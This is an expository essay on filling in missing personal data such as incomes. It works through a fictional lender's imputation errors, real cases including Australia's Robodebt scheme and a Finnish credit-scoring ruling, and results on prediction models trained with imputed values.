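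Averages that are right for the groups used in the imputation can be wrong for other groups. Suppose again that casual workers make up 80% of low earners and 20% of high earners in each age group, but that withholding depends only on age. The lender fills in missing incomes by age, not occupation.

| Withholders under MAR | Number | True mean income | Mean filled-in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
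| Older | 200 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Casual workers | 116 | $42,100 | $57,600 |
| Salaried workers | 134 | $71,800 | $58,400 |

The difference in pay between casual and salaried workers almost disappears because the program used no information that could preserve it. Salaried workers are 16 of the 20 eligible people refused. Nicoletti and Peracchi (2006), in *The effects of income imputation on microanalyses*, looked for this kind of problem in a European household survey whose organisers had filled in missing incomes under MAR. They warn that imputed incomes can bias an analysis if the imputation left out relevant variables, and offer a way to check.

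Simple methods can also widen gaps between groups when a model makes the decision. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) deleted values under different mechanisms, filled them in and trained several kinds of classification model. Filling in the most common value or values from similar records gave the least fair results on average, and leaving out incomplete records gave the fairest. The less fair methods also tended to be less accurate. A lender can leave out incomplete records when preparing data for a model, but it still has to decide on applicants whose records are incomplete.

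### Errors that cancel in the total

Real records show the same combination of acceptable totals and poor individual values. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, September 2026) compares 18 income and benefit variables in the Current Population Survey's annual supplement with administrative records covering more than two decades. It measures both net bias, in which overstatements and understatements cancel, and absolute error, which adds up their sizes.

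When incomes are missing at random (MAR), the lender's age-group means have no net bias. They overstate the incomes of the 110 low earners by a total of $3 million and understate those of the 140 high earners by the same amount. The absolute errors add up to $6 million, an average of $24,000 for each person who withheld their income.

Meyer and colleagues found that imputed values in the survey were "particularly noisy", with positive and negative errors that tended to offset each other. Absolute error also tended to rise over time, even for variables whose net bias was stable, so an agency that checked only its totals would have missed the increase. For nearly half of the 18 variables, net bias exceeded 40%, and absolute errors added up to more than 80% of the true total. These percentages cover all sources of error, including false answers and people the survey missed, so imputation accounts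 for only part of them.

*Errors in Reporting and Imputation of Government Benefits and Their Implications* also used linked records and found that people who skipped questions about benefits were more likely to receive them than people with the same recorded characteristics who answered. Imputing from those characteristics would therefore understate receipt among nonrespondents. Error rates differed sharply by race, ethnicity and income. For models of who receives benefits, the evidence from the linked data supported leaving nonrespondents out rather than using their imputed values.

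### How often imputation recovers the right value

Linked records may contain errors, so another way to test an imputation method is to delete known values and see whether the method can restore them. Tam and Holmberg (2026), in *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods*, did this with 30,000 working-age people from the 2021 Australian census. They deleted each selected person's income, hours of work, industry and occupation together. The chance of deletion rose with income, so the data were MNAR by design.

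They then filled in the values with three methods. The first copied all four values from the most similar remaining person, the second took the most common value among the five most similar people, and the third used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The methods used nine variables, including age, sex, state, health and whether the person had a job. The table gives the results when the researchers deleted 5% of records (1,500 people).

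| Share of deleted records with the right value | Most similar person | Five most similar people | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (16 categories) | 12.5% | 11.0% | 17.1% |
| Hours worked (8 categories) | 33.7% | 36.1% | 40.8% |
| Occupation (9 categories) | 36.3% | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| All four variables | 3.7% | 2.7% | 3.4% |

Picking one of the 16 income categories at random would be right about 6% of the time, so the methods did better than chance, but they still put more than four in five people in the wrong category.

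Measured over the whole population, the same results look excellent. With a share ρ of records deleted and a share q of those restored correctly, the share of all records that are correct is

(1 − ρ) + ρq.

With ρ at 5%, this score cannot fall below 95%, even if every imputation is wrong. All three methods scored about 95.2%. Under MAR, the lender's decisions are right for all 750 respondents and 150 of the 250 withholders, so it could similarly advertise 90% accuracy, truthfully, while being wrong about 40% of the people whose incomes it guessed.

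The researchers deleted values most often for employed people, and the methods restored those values least accurately. Each method restored all four values correctly for about one or none of the 1,201 employed people affected. The methods restored all four for 13% to 18% of people outside the labour force, most of whom share the same "not working" codes for hours, industry and occupation. Premise 2 hardly applies to those three variables when everybody has the same value.

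The study doesn't measure how often imputation would lead to a wrong decision. Someone placed in a neighbouring income category may still be on the right side of a cut-off, so the low hit rates overstate how often a decision based on a cut-off would be wrong. The deletion rule also made a person in the top income category about 20 times as likely to lose their values as someone in the bottom one, a much larger gap than in the American records. Because every deletion depended on income, the results don't separate the errors caused by MNAR from those that would occur under MAR. Tam and Holmberg suggest collecting variables that better predict what is missing instead of refining the algorithm.

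### Measuring groups and predicting persons

An estimate that is too inaccurate for a decision about one person may be good enough to measure a group. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) call any inference of someone's gender a prediction, and reserve "imputation" for predictions that people use to audit or describe existing structures and interpret only in the aggregate. On their definition, a lender that fills in an applicant's missing income to decide on a loan is making a prediction but not an imputation. Statisticians use "imputation" more broadly.

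The same technique can be used to study groups or to make decisions about individuals. US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, but in 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of race to detect disparities in car lending. Dong and Wang describe a common technique for this, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. The estimates may be wrong about many individuals, but a regulator can still use them to detect that a lender charges one group more. An advertiser could use the same technique to choose which advertisement each person sees, but then each error would affect the person whose race was wrongly estimated.

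Dong and Wang also recommend keeping estimates as probabilities when measuring groups, instead of assigning each person to a category. For example, the lender can estimate how many withholders are eligible under MAR by counting each younger person as 0.4 and each older person as 0.6. This gives 140, the right answer, while assigning each person to the more likely category first gives 200. But the lender has to either approve or reject each applicant, so it must round when it makes individual decisions.

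They object even to accurate predictions of gender. They distinguish an estimate's validity (how well it measures something) from its legitimacy (whether it deserves authority over the person), and argue that predicting gender lacks legitimacy because it takes from people the authority to say what their gender is. This argument doesn't transfer easily to income, because an employer's records can settle what someone's salary is, and people don't have the final word on their earnings just because the earnings are theirs. The argument for interpreting estimates in the aggregate does transfer, since it rests on how uncertain any individual estimate is.

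### Two objections

Like all predictions, imputed values are sometimes wrong. That alone is not a reason to reject imputation, because the same objection would rule out most decisions made under uncertainty. Lenders cannot know who will repay, and doctors cannot know who will recover, so both have to act on probabilities.

This is correct, and the lender's alternatives aren't obviously better. Under MAR, the lender would make 140 wrong decisions by refusing all 250 withholders, 110 by approving them all, and 100 by using age-group means. No method that uses only age can be expected to do better than age-group means. So the argument from the three premises is not a reason to stop estimating.

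A lender has reason to treat an estimated income differently from a known one. When it predicts repayment, it knows it is predicting and can set its standards to allow for error. With naive imputation, a guess enters the record as an income, and the lender's rule treats it like any other. Nobody knows today whether an applicant will repay next year, but most applicants who withhold their income know what they earn, so the lender could remove much of the error by finding out. The errors caused by imputation also fall entirely on people with blanks in their records, while uncertainty about repayment affects every applicant.

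Better models reduce the error only as far as their information allows. *Digital twins* are language models that researchers prompt to answer questions as a particular person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave models rich data about each individual and measured an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random guessing. The rich data improved the correlation between the models' answers and people's own, but brought no significant gain in accuracy over a few demographic facts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models stayed close to the population's typical answers on personality questionnaires. Such answers have a low average error because most people are fairly typical, but they are least accurate for people who aren't. GPT-4, now an old model, came closest to predicting individuals, so newer models may do better. A lender's model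 would still need information that distinguishes an older applicant on $30,000 from one on $80,000.

Disclosed answers are often wrong too. Meyer and colleagues found that the survey's largest source of bias was respondents failing to report income or benefits they had received, and they conclude that more accurate answers would improve the statistics more than higher response rates would. False answers also carry over into the imputed values, because the program fills gaps with what other people reported.

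But the largest source of bias in a total does not necessarily cause the most wrong decisions. Suppose that in the MAR version, one in ten of the low earners who answer claims to earn $80,000. These 39 false answers overstate the respondents' total income by $1.95 million. They also raise the younger group's average from $50,000 to $53,000, above the cut-off, so the lender now approves everyone who withheld their income.

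| | False answers | Imputed values |
|---|---|---|
| Net overstatement of income | $1.95 million | $0.55 million |
| Wrong decisions | 39 of 750 respondents (5%) | 110 of 250 withholders (44%) |

The false answers cause nearly four-fifths of the bias directly, and some of the rest by distorting the averages. Yet most of the wrong decisions are about people who withheld their income. To produce as many wrong decisions about people who answered, 28% of the low earners among them would have to lie. That could happen if the lender never checked, because applicants have a motive to exaggerate. A lender worried about both problems would have to verify some of the stated incomes and find out some of the missing ones.

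## Cases in which estimated personal data decided the outcome

The lender and its 1,000 applicants are fictional, but governments and companies have used estimated figures to decide real cases. An Australian department used estimated incomes to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. A credit company in Finland judged a man by the payment records of people who shared his age, sex, language and place of residence. US regulations let credit card issuers estimate an applicant's income.

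### Robodebt: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The amount of benefit due depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported to the Department of Human Services. The tax office's figure covered the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the automated process. The department's system

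1. took the person's earnings for the year from tax-office records;
2. divided them equally among the fortnights of the year;
3. compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit;
4. invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported;
5. if they did not prove it, recalculated the benefit using the average and demanded the difference.

Unlike the lender, the department already had a figure for each fortnight, reported by the recipient, but it lacked proof that the figure was right. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year. If people could not document what they had earned years before, the department replaced their reports with its estimate.

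Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, earning nothing. An invented benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The tax office records $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. With that income, the benefit would be

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50.

The department concludes that it overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and demands $5,850. The person owes nothing.

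Two other people could have identical records: $26,000 for the year, 13 fortnights on full benefit and no reported earnings in those fortnights.

| Actual earnings | Benefit received | Benefit due | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 a fortnight before going on benefit, nothing while on it | $6,500 | $6,500 | $0 | $5,850 |
| $1,000 every fortnight, all year | $6,500 | $650 | $5,850 | $5,850 |
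| Nothing before going on benefit, $2,000 a fortnight while on it | $6,500 | $0 | $6,500 | $5,850 |

The yearly income is correct in all three cases, but the debt is correct only for the second person. The income record gives the department a reason to ask when the money came in. If the department averages the income instead, it is assuming that the money came in evenly.

Averaging gives the right total for someone who is on this benefit all year and always earns between $100 and $1,100 a fortnight. In that range, each extra dollar of earnings reduces the benefit by 50 cents, so the total benefit due depends only on the total earned. The errors come from fortnights outside the range and from people who were on benefit for only part of the year.

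Few recipients had incomes steady enough for averaging to work. Peter Whiteford, who studies social policy, analysed government data on them for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. In an article republished by Austaxpolicy, he reports that among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment payment, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of people with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. Most unemployed people and students also received benefits for only part of the year.

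Deanna Amato's case closely resembles the invented one. She worked full time for the first six months of a tax year, then stopped work to study and claimed a student payment. The department spread her wages over all twelve months and demanded repayment. Amato told the royal commission that the mistake was "really obvious".

Some recipients had under-reported their earnings, by mistake or on purpose, and their debts were at least partly real. But the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule. If few people hide income, a record like the one in the table probably belongs to someone with no undeclared income.

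### Refunds, compensation and accountability

Before the scheme began, lawyers and officials at the Department of Social Services had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. By the end of 2016 the public was complaining about inaccurate debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. Amato brought a test case in 2019, and that September the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. The government then stopped raising debts from averages alone, cancelled the existing ones and promised refunds.

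According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. These figures count debts that relied on averaging, including any that a proper calculation would have partly confirmed.

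In that case the court approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the money was interest for some of the people affected. The government also agreed not to pursue invalid debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then took evidence on who had known what. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its report as calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. It said that people affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules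 and algorithms. Such experts would have found the division into equal fortnights in Robodebt's rules. The commission also suggested a body to audit automated decision systems. According to Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments, the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

New evidence from the royal commission led to a second settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a Federal Court judge approved it on 23 June 2026. The settlement totals A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million will go to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS reports that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

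The compensation could have reduced people's benefits if the government had counted it as income. Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to prevent this (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments will also be exempt from tax and should reach claimants before the end of 2026. Over the summer, the company that financed the lawsuit was still appealing over its own share, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

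The royal commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation, which helps explain why that check failed. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to its investigators were inadmissible in criminal courts and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

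### A credit refusal in Finland

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the credit company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company found no payment defaults in its own records or in the national credit file. It did not ask about his income or look into his finances. Instead it used a scoring service that awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the applicant's sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

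The company never asked applicants for their income, so none had withheld it. Because income was missing for everyone (M = 1), it was trivially missing completely at random (MCAR), and selective withholding could not have biased the score. But the company still could not distinguish an applicant who could afford the purchase from one who could not if both had clean records and the same four characteristics.

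When the man asked for reasons, the company first replied that it did not have to give any. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took up the complaint, and the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in March 2018 that the company had discriminated on several grounds. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed. The Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset reported that the company had six months to comply. The order changed how the company had to treat future applicants but did not give the man the credit he had wanted.

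The company's country manager objected that lenders must be free to choose their customers and that many other lenders used similar scoring. In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the ombudsman agreed that many other lenders did so and asked them to review their methods. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but never did, so the decision is final.

Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, quote the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim, but held that this means "the assessment of an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". A lender could not decide solely by applying a model of other people's behaviour to the applicant. The tribunal also found that the company had shown nothing to support the assumption that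 data about an area reveal whether one of its residents can repay.

This reasoning would apply to almost any decision made from group averages, including the invented lender's. The ruling may be narrower, because the score consisted largely of characteristics that discrimination law protects. The tribunal did not have to decide whether a score built from, say, occupation and type of housing would have been lawful. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that UK law does not protect people from discrimination based on income or poverty. A UK lender that rejected someone for owning an Android phone, which may indicate a lower income, would not break discrimination law for that reason alone.

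They also propose a way of testing whether a model's errors fall unequally on protected groups. Let ε be the estimated probability of an outcome minus the true one, x_p the protected characteristics, and x_l the characteristics a lender may legitimately use. Their condition, "conditional estimation parity", is

E(ε | x_p, x_l) = E(ε | x_l).

Among people with the same legitimate characteristics, the average error should not depend on protected characteristics. This is hard to check, because nobody observes the true probability. The condition also concerns only average errors, so under MAR the invented lender's age-group means would pass a similar test for age, even though they lead to wrong decisions.

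Finland's financial regulator later applied the ruling to banks. In a notice to lenders, FIN-FSA (2020) wrote that they must assess creditworthiness from adequate and verified information about income and other finances, and may generally use statistical methods to complement it. The regulator also summarised the tribunal's view that a lender may never use sex, that using native language was particularly reprehensible, and that age may be acceptable mainly for young applicants.

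### Modelled income and US credit cards

US card issuers have more freedom to estimate, because the CFPB's commentary on § 1026.51 lets them use modelled income when they check whether a person can make the minimum payments. The rule goes back to the Federal Reserve's *Truth in Lending* (2010), which implemented a 2009 credit card law. According to *Summary of final CARD Act clarifications* on Mondaq, a legal news site, the Federal Reserve kept this permission when it later clarified the rules.

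The CFPB's rule, whose text had not changed since 2013 when last checked in August 2026, attaches conditions to this permission. An issuer must have written policies that use at least one of three measures: debt relative to income, debt relative to assets, or the income left after debt payments. It may not give a card to someone with no income or assets. An applicant under 21 needs financial information showing an independent ability to pay, or a co-signer who can pay. None of these conditions requires the issuer to tell applicants that it has estimated their income, or to allow for the estimate's uncertainty. An issuer that uses the estimate as if it were the applicant's actual income is using naive imputation.

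There are good practical reasons to allow this. The rule also applies when an issuer decides on its own to raise an existing customer's limit, and that customer may not have filled in a form for years. Without a model or another source, the issuer would have to contact every such customer. Asking also doesn't guarantee a true answer. The commentary lets issuers rely on an applicant's stated income without further inquiry, and a good model's estimate may be closer to the truth than an exaggerated claim.

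A rough estimate is also often enough to apply the rule. Suppose an issuer requires debt payments to stay within 40% of income, and the new card's minimum payment is $60 a month.

| Existing debt payments | Income needed to qualify | Applicant who earns $30,000 | Applicant who earns $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 a month | $13,800 a year | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| $1,500 a month | $46,800 a year | Does not qualify | Qualifies |

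The estimate of an applicant's income decides the outcome when their debts are large. If the issuer fills in $60,000 for someone who earns $30,000, it approves a person whose debt payments would take 62% of their income. When the debts are small, the issuer reaches the right decision whether it estimates $30,000, $60,000 or $80,000.

Evidence on how often this matters is limited. *Income and the CARD Act's Ability-to-pay Rule*, a study published by the Boston Fed, examined accounts at five banks that make up about half of the US card market. It found that the rule had not been a binding constraint on credit limit increases, which suggests that an error in modelled income would rarely have changed whether the rule permitted an increase. The study does not cover people whose first application failed, and an issuer may apply a stricter income test of its own.

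The Finnish tribunal asked for an assessment of the individual, whereas the US commentary treats a reasonable estimate as enough.

### Correcting an estimated value in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate for the purpose it is used for. People can ask to see the data an organisation holds about them, and to have it corrected if it is inaccurate or completed if it is incomplete.

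A filled-in income may not count as inaccurate. "Applicants of this age earn $60,000 on average" can be true even if this applicant earns $30,000. The EU's data protection authorities discussed a similar case in their guidelines on profiling, finalised in 2018. A clinic's computer places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease, and the patient never develops it. The authorities reasoned that the profile was not necessarily inaccurate, since it gave only a probability, but that the patient could add a supplementary statement. A lender that stores the average as "income: $60,000" has a much weaker defence, because it has recorded a false statement about the person.

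To correct the estimate, people who withheld their income also have to reveal it. Someone who withheld it because they distrust the lender may prefer to leave the estimate uncorrected.

Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

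The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports that, after a separate complaint, Finland's data protection authority classed the company's online credit service as automated decision-making under Article 22. The service had ignored applicants' financial position and applied an upper age limit. The authority ordered the company to change how it assessed creditworthiness and to explain to the complainant the system's logic, its role in the decision and the consequences.

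Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have since strengthened these rights. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the scoring company could avoid Article 22 because it didn't refuse anyone itself, while the lender might not know how the score was calculated. The same reasoning could cover a company that sells estimated incomes to lenders that apply a fixed income cut-off.

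The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be suitable to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

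Such an explanation could expose an imputed value. Under MAR, the hypothetical lender fills in $50,000 for a younger applicant who earns $80,000 but left the income box empty, and it refuses the loan. If the lender explains that an income of $52,000 would have led to approval, the applicant learns that the lender guessed their income and that the guess led to the refusal.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, sets more specific rules for credit. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, and verify it where necessary. If the assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision. These rules make it harder for a lender to justify relying on an age-group average alone. In November 2025, however,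 the European Commission proposed allowing automated decisions for contracts even where a human could make them.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

US law relies more on requiring lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, the equal credit opportunity rules, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It may not simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

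The reason can be as short as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender need not state what income it used or that the figure came from a model. Applicants who left the income box empty can infer that the lender estimated it, but those who stated an income may not realise the lender used a different figure.

If the lender relied on a report from a credit reporting company, it must also name that company. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, which the company must investigate. An estimate from the lender's own model does not appear in such a report, so the applicant has to dispute it with the lender. A person whose income the model overstated may receive no adverse-action notice, because the lender approved the card.

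## When prediction works despite missing values

Robodebt put an average income into a fixed formula, and the invented lender compares a filled-in income with a fixed cut-off. Both treat the estimate as the person's income. A model that learns from outcomes need not do that, which is the best argument for crude imputation. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, proved that an organisation can fill gaps by almost any fixed rule, even with the same number for everyone, and still get the best achievable predictions if it then trains a flexible enough model on enough data. The result holds for MNAR data as well as for MCAR and MAR.

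### How a model recognises a filled-in record

Suppose the lender had already lent to 1,000 earlier applicants, regardless of income, and recorded who repaid. They had the same ages and incomes as the current 1,000 and withheld their incomes by the same MNAR rule. For simplicity, everyone who earned $80,000 repaid and nobody who earned $30,000 did. The lender fills in each missing income with the average stated income for the person's age group, then trains a model to predict repayment from age and income.

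| Record after imputation | People | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, $30,000 | 180 | 0% |
| Younger, $55,000 (filled in) | 140 | 14% |
| Younger, $80,000 | 180 | 100% |
| Older, $30,000 | 120 | 0% |
| Older, $64,600 (filled in) | 110 | 27% |
| Older, $80,000 | 270 | 100% |

Nobody in this population earns $55,000 or $64,600, so the two figures work as codes for "younger, no answer" and "older, no answer". The model learns that only 50 of the 250 withholders (20%) repaid. If the lender approves only applicants who are more likely than not to repay, it now refuses all 250 current withholders. That is the wrong decision for 50 eligible people, whereas the income cut-off, using the same filled-in values, approved all 250 and was wrong about 200.

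Filling in $0 for everyone would work equally well, but filling in $80,000 would not, because the model couldn't distinguish younger people who withheld their income from younger people who really earn $80,000. Of the 320 records with the values "younger, $80,000", 200 would show repayment, so the model would approve all 320, including 120 low earners.

### The theorem and its conditions

For Le Morvan and her co-authors, the best prediction is the one with the lowest mean squared error, which is

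E(Y | obs, M),

the average outcome Y among people with the same observed values and the same blanks. Their proof shows that a model can recover this from completed records. With three continuous predictors, complete records spread through a three-dimensional space. Records with one filled-in value all lie on a surface within it, records with two lie on a curve, and records with three sit at a single point. A complete record has zero probability of landing exactly on the surface, so its position reveals which values are filled in. One function can therefore give the right prediction for every pattern of blanks.

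Some rules for filling in missing values are exceptions because they hide which value was missing. If a form asks for this year's income and last year's, and the program fills in whichever is missing by copying the other, every record with one missing income ends up with two equal incomes, and no model could determine which one was missing.

The theorem's assumption that predictors are continuous matters for incomes, because people round them. Some applicants would type in exactly $55,000, and the model could not distinguish them from applicants whose blanks were filled with that number. Giving the model M as a separate column fixes this. The theorem also assumes that, once the observed values and the pattern of blanks are known, the remaining noise in the outcome averages zero. Under this assumption, blanks can help predict repayment only through what they indicate about the missing values.

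A flexible model can approximate any relationship as its data grow, but a straight line can't. A line fitted by least squares to each age group passes through the group's average income and average repayment rate. Each withholder's filled-in income is the group average, so the line predicts a 40% chance of repayment for younger withholders and 60% for older ones. The lender would approve the 110 older withholders and make 100 wrong decisions among the 250 withholders, twice as many as with the flexible model.

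The amount of data matters because the function the model has to learn can jump, giving very different predictions for nearly identical values. A younger applicant who states $54,900 may have an even chance of repaying, while one whose missing value was filled in at $55,000 has a 14% chance. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that such jumps are generally unavoidable even when the filled-in values are the best possible estimates. In their simulations with 50 predictors, half of the values deleted and 100,000 training records, adding missingness indicators to mean imputation markedly improved a neural network's predictions when the data were MNAR. The network therefore did not have enough data to recover the missingness patterns without the indicators.

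The same work shows that even a perfect rule for complete records is generally still suboptimal when missing values are replaced with their best possible estimates, although this approach works for linear rules such as the lender's 1% fee.

The filled-in value also has to mean the same thing when the model is used as it did in training. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) simulated 600 combinations of conditions for medical prediction models. It found that if doctors will use a model on patients with missing values, its developers must build and test it with the same imputation method the doctors will use. Models built with another method generally gave risks that were too high or too low. Similarly, a lender that filled gaps with an average of $55,000 in training and later updated the average to $58,000 would be giving its model a code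 for missing values that it wasn't trained on.

### How much better imputation helps

If filling gaps with a constant can be good enough in theory, accurate imputation may help little in practice. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, tested this on 19 datasets by deleting 20% or 50% of the values completely at random, which favours good imputation. They combined four imputation methods with three prediction models, with and without indicators, and measured accuracy by R², the share of variation that the estimates explain.

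Gains in prediction were typically a tenth or less of the gains in imputation. The strongest of the three models was XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. With XGBoost, raising the R² of the imputations by 0.3 raised the R² of the predictions by about 0.0075. When the deletions were MNAR, better imputation mattered even less, and without indicators it made the two stronger models slightly worse on average, mainly because a realistic estimate is harder to recognise as a filled-in value than a repeated average.

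Indicators improved predictions even under MCAR, when a blank contains no information about the outcome. To find out why, Le Morvan and Varoquaux shuffled the indicators within each record, which preserved the number of missing values but hid which ones were missing, and the benefit disappeared. They explain the benefit by suggesting that an indicator works as a switch, letting a model treat a filled-in value differently from an observed one.

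A larger and more recent comparison, *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026), reached a similar result for classification. It used 98 datasets and measured each method's accuracy as a share of the accuracy achieved with complete data. When training and test data had the same kind and amount of missingness, mean imputation kept 89.0% of that accuracy, and the best method, which learned its imputations and predictions together, kept 89.3%. How closely a method restored the deleted values was only weakly correlated with how well the resulting model predicted (0.16 and 0.32 in two sets of tests).

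These results support filling in a mean only as a step in training a prediction model, because the filled-in values still distort the distribution of the data (*Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?*, 2025).

### Two prediction targets

MAR is central to estimating averages, yet Le Morvan's theorem does without it. Catoire and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by separating two quantities that a model might predict:

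missingness-conditional: P(Y | obs, M)

missingness-unconditional: P(Y | obs).

The first uses the observed values and the fact that others are missing. The second uses the observed values alone.

One example is a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether a patient takes anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting. Patients with a brain injury are less able to say what they take, so injury is more likely when the answer is missing. If the answer is missing and nothing else is known, the unconditional prediction is the injury rate among all patients, and the conditional prediction is the higher rate among patients who gave no answer. The two predictions also differ for patients who do answer, because injury is less likely among them.

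In the lender's MNAR version, 20 of the 140 younger people who withhold their income repay, so the missingness-conditional chance of repayment for one of them is 14%. The missingness-unconditional chance is based on all younger people, of whom 200 out of 500 repay, or 40%. Both figures are correct for the groups they describe.

The two targets coincide when the pattern of blanks is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same observed values. This condition holds in the lender's MCAR and MAR versions, where younger withholders repay at the same 40% rate as other younger applicants. MAR alone does not guarantee it. A hospital's past records include each patient's eventual diagnosis, so the blanks can depend on the diagnosis and still be MAR. A new patient's diagnosis is unknown, and a missing answer still gives information about it.

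A model can learn to predict an outcome from the values present and which ones are missing, whether or not they are missing at random, because each past record shows which values are blank. The lender can count how many earlier applicants who withheld their income repaid their loans, without knowing what any of them earned.

The unconditional target can require information that the lender doesn't have. For someone who states an income,

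P(Y | age, income) = P(Y, M = 0 | age, income) + P(Y, M = 1 | age, income).

The last term concerns people who have that income but withheld it, and the lender cannot tell which withholders they are. This problem does not affect predictions for the withholders in this example. If the lender knows every outcome, it can ignore income and count their repayments by age. When several variables have blanks, however, the same problem affects incomplete records too. MAR is enough to overcome it, given correctly specified models. Catoire and colleagues prove that a weaker condition can also be enough. The blanks may depend on the outcome, as long as they are unrelated to the missing values once the outcome and the observed values are known, and the training data meet some conditions on which outcomes are missing.

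### Separate models, indicators and averaging

The most direct way to reach the missingness-conditional target is to train a separate model for each pattern of blanks. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, call these pattern submodels. They work under any mechanism because the total expected loss is a weighted sum,

expected loss = Σ P(M = m) × expected loss among people with pattern m,

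and making each term as small as possible makes the sum as small as possible. The lender would have one model for people who state their income, using age and income, and another for people who don't, using age alone. The cost is the number of models. A form with d optional questions has 2ᵈ possible patterns, so ten questions produce 1,024.

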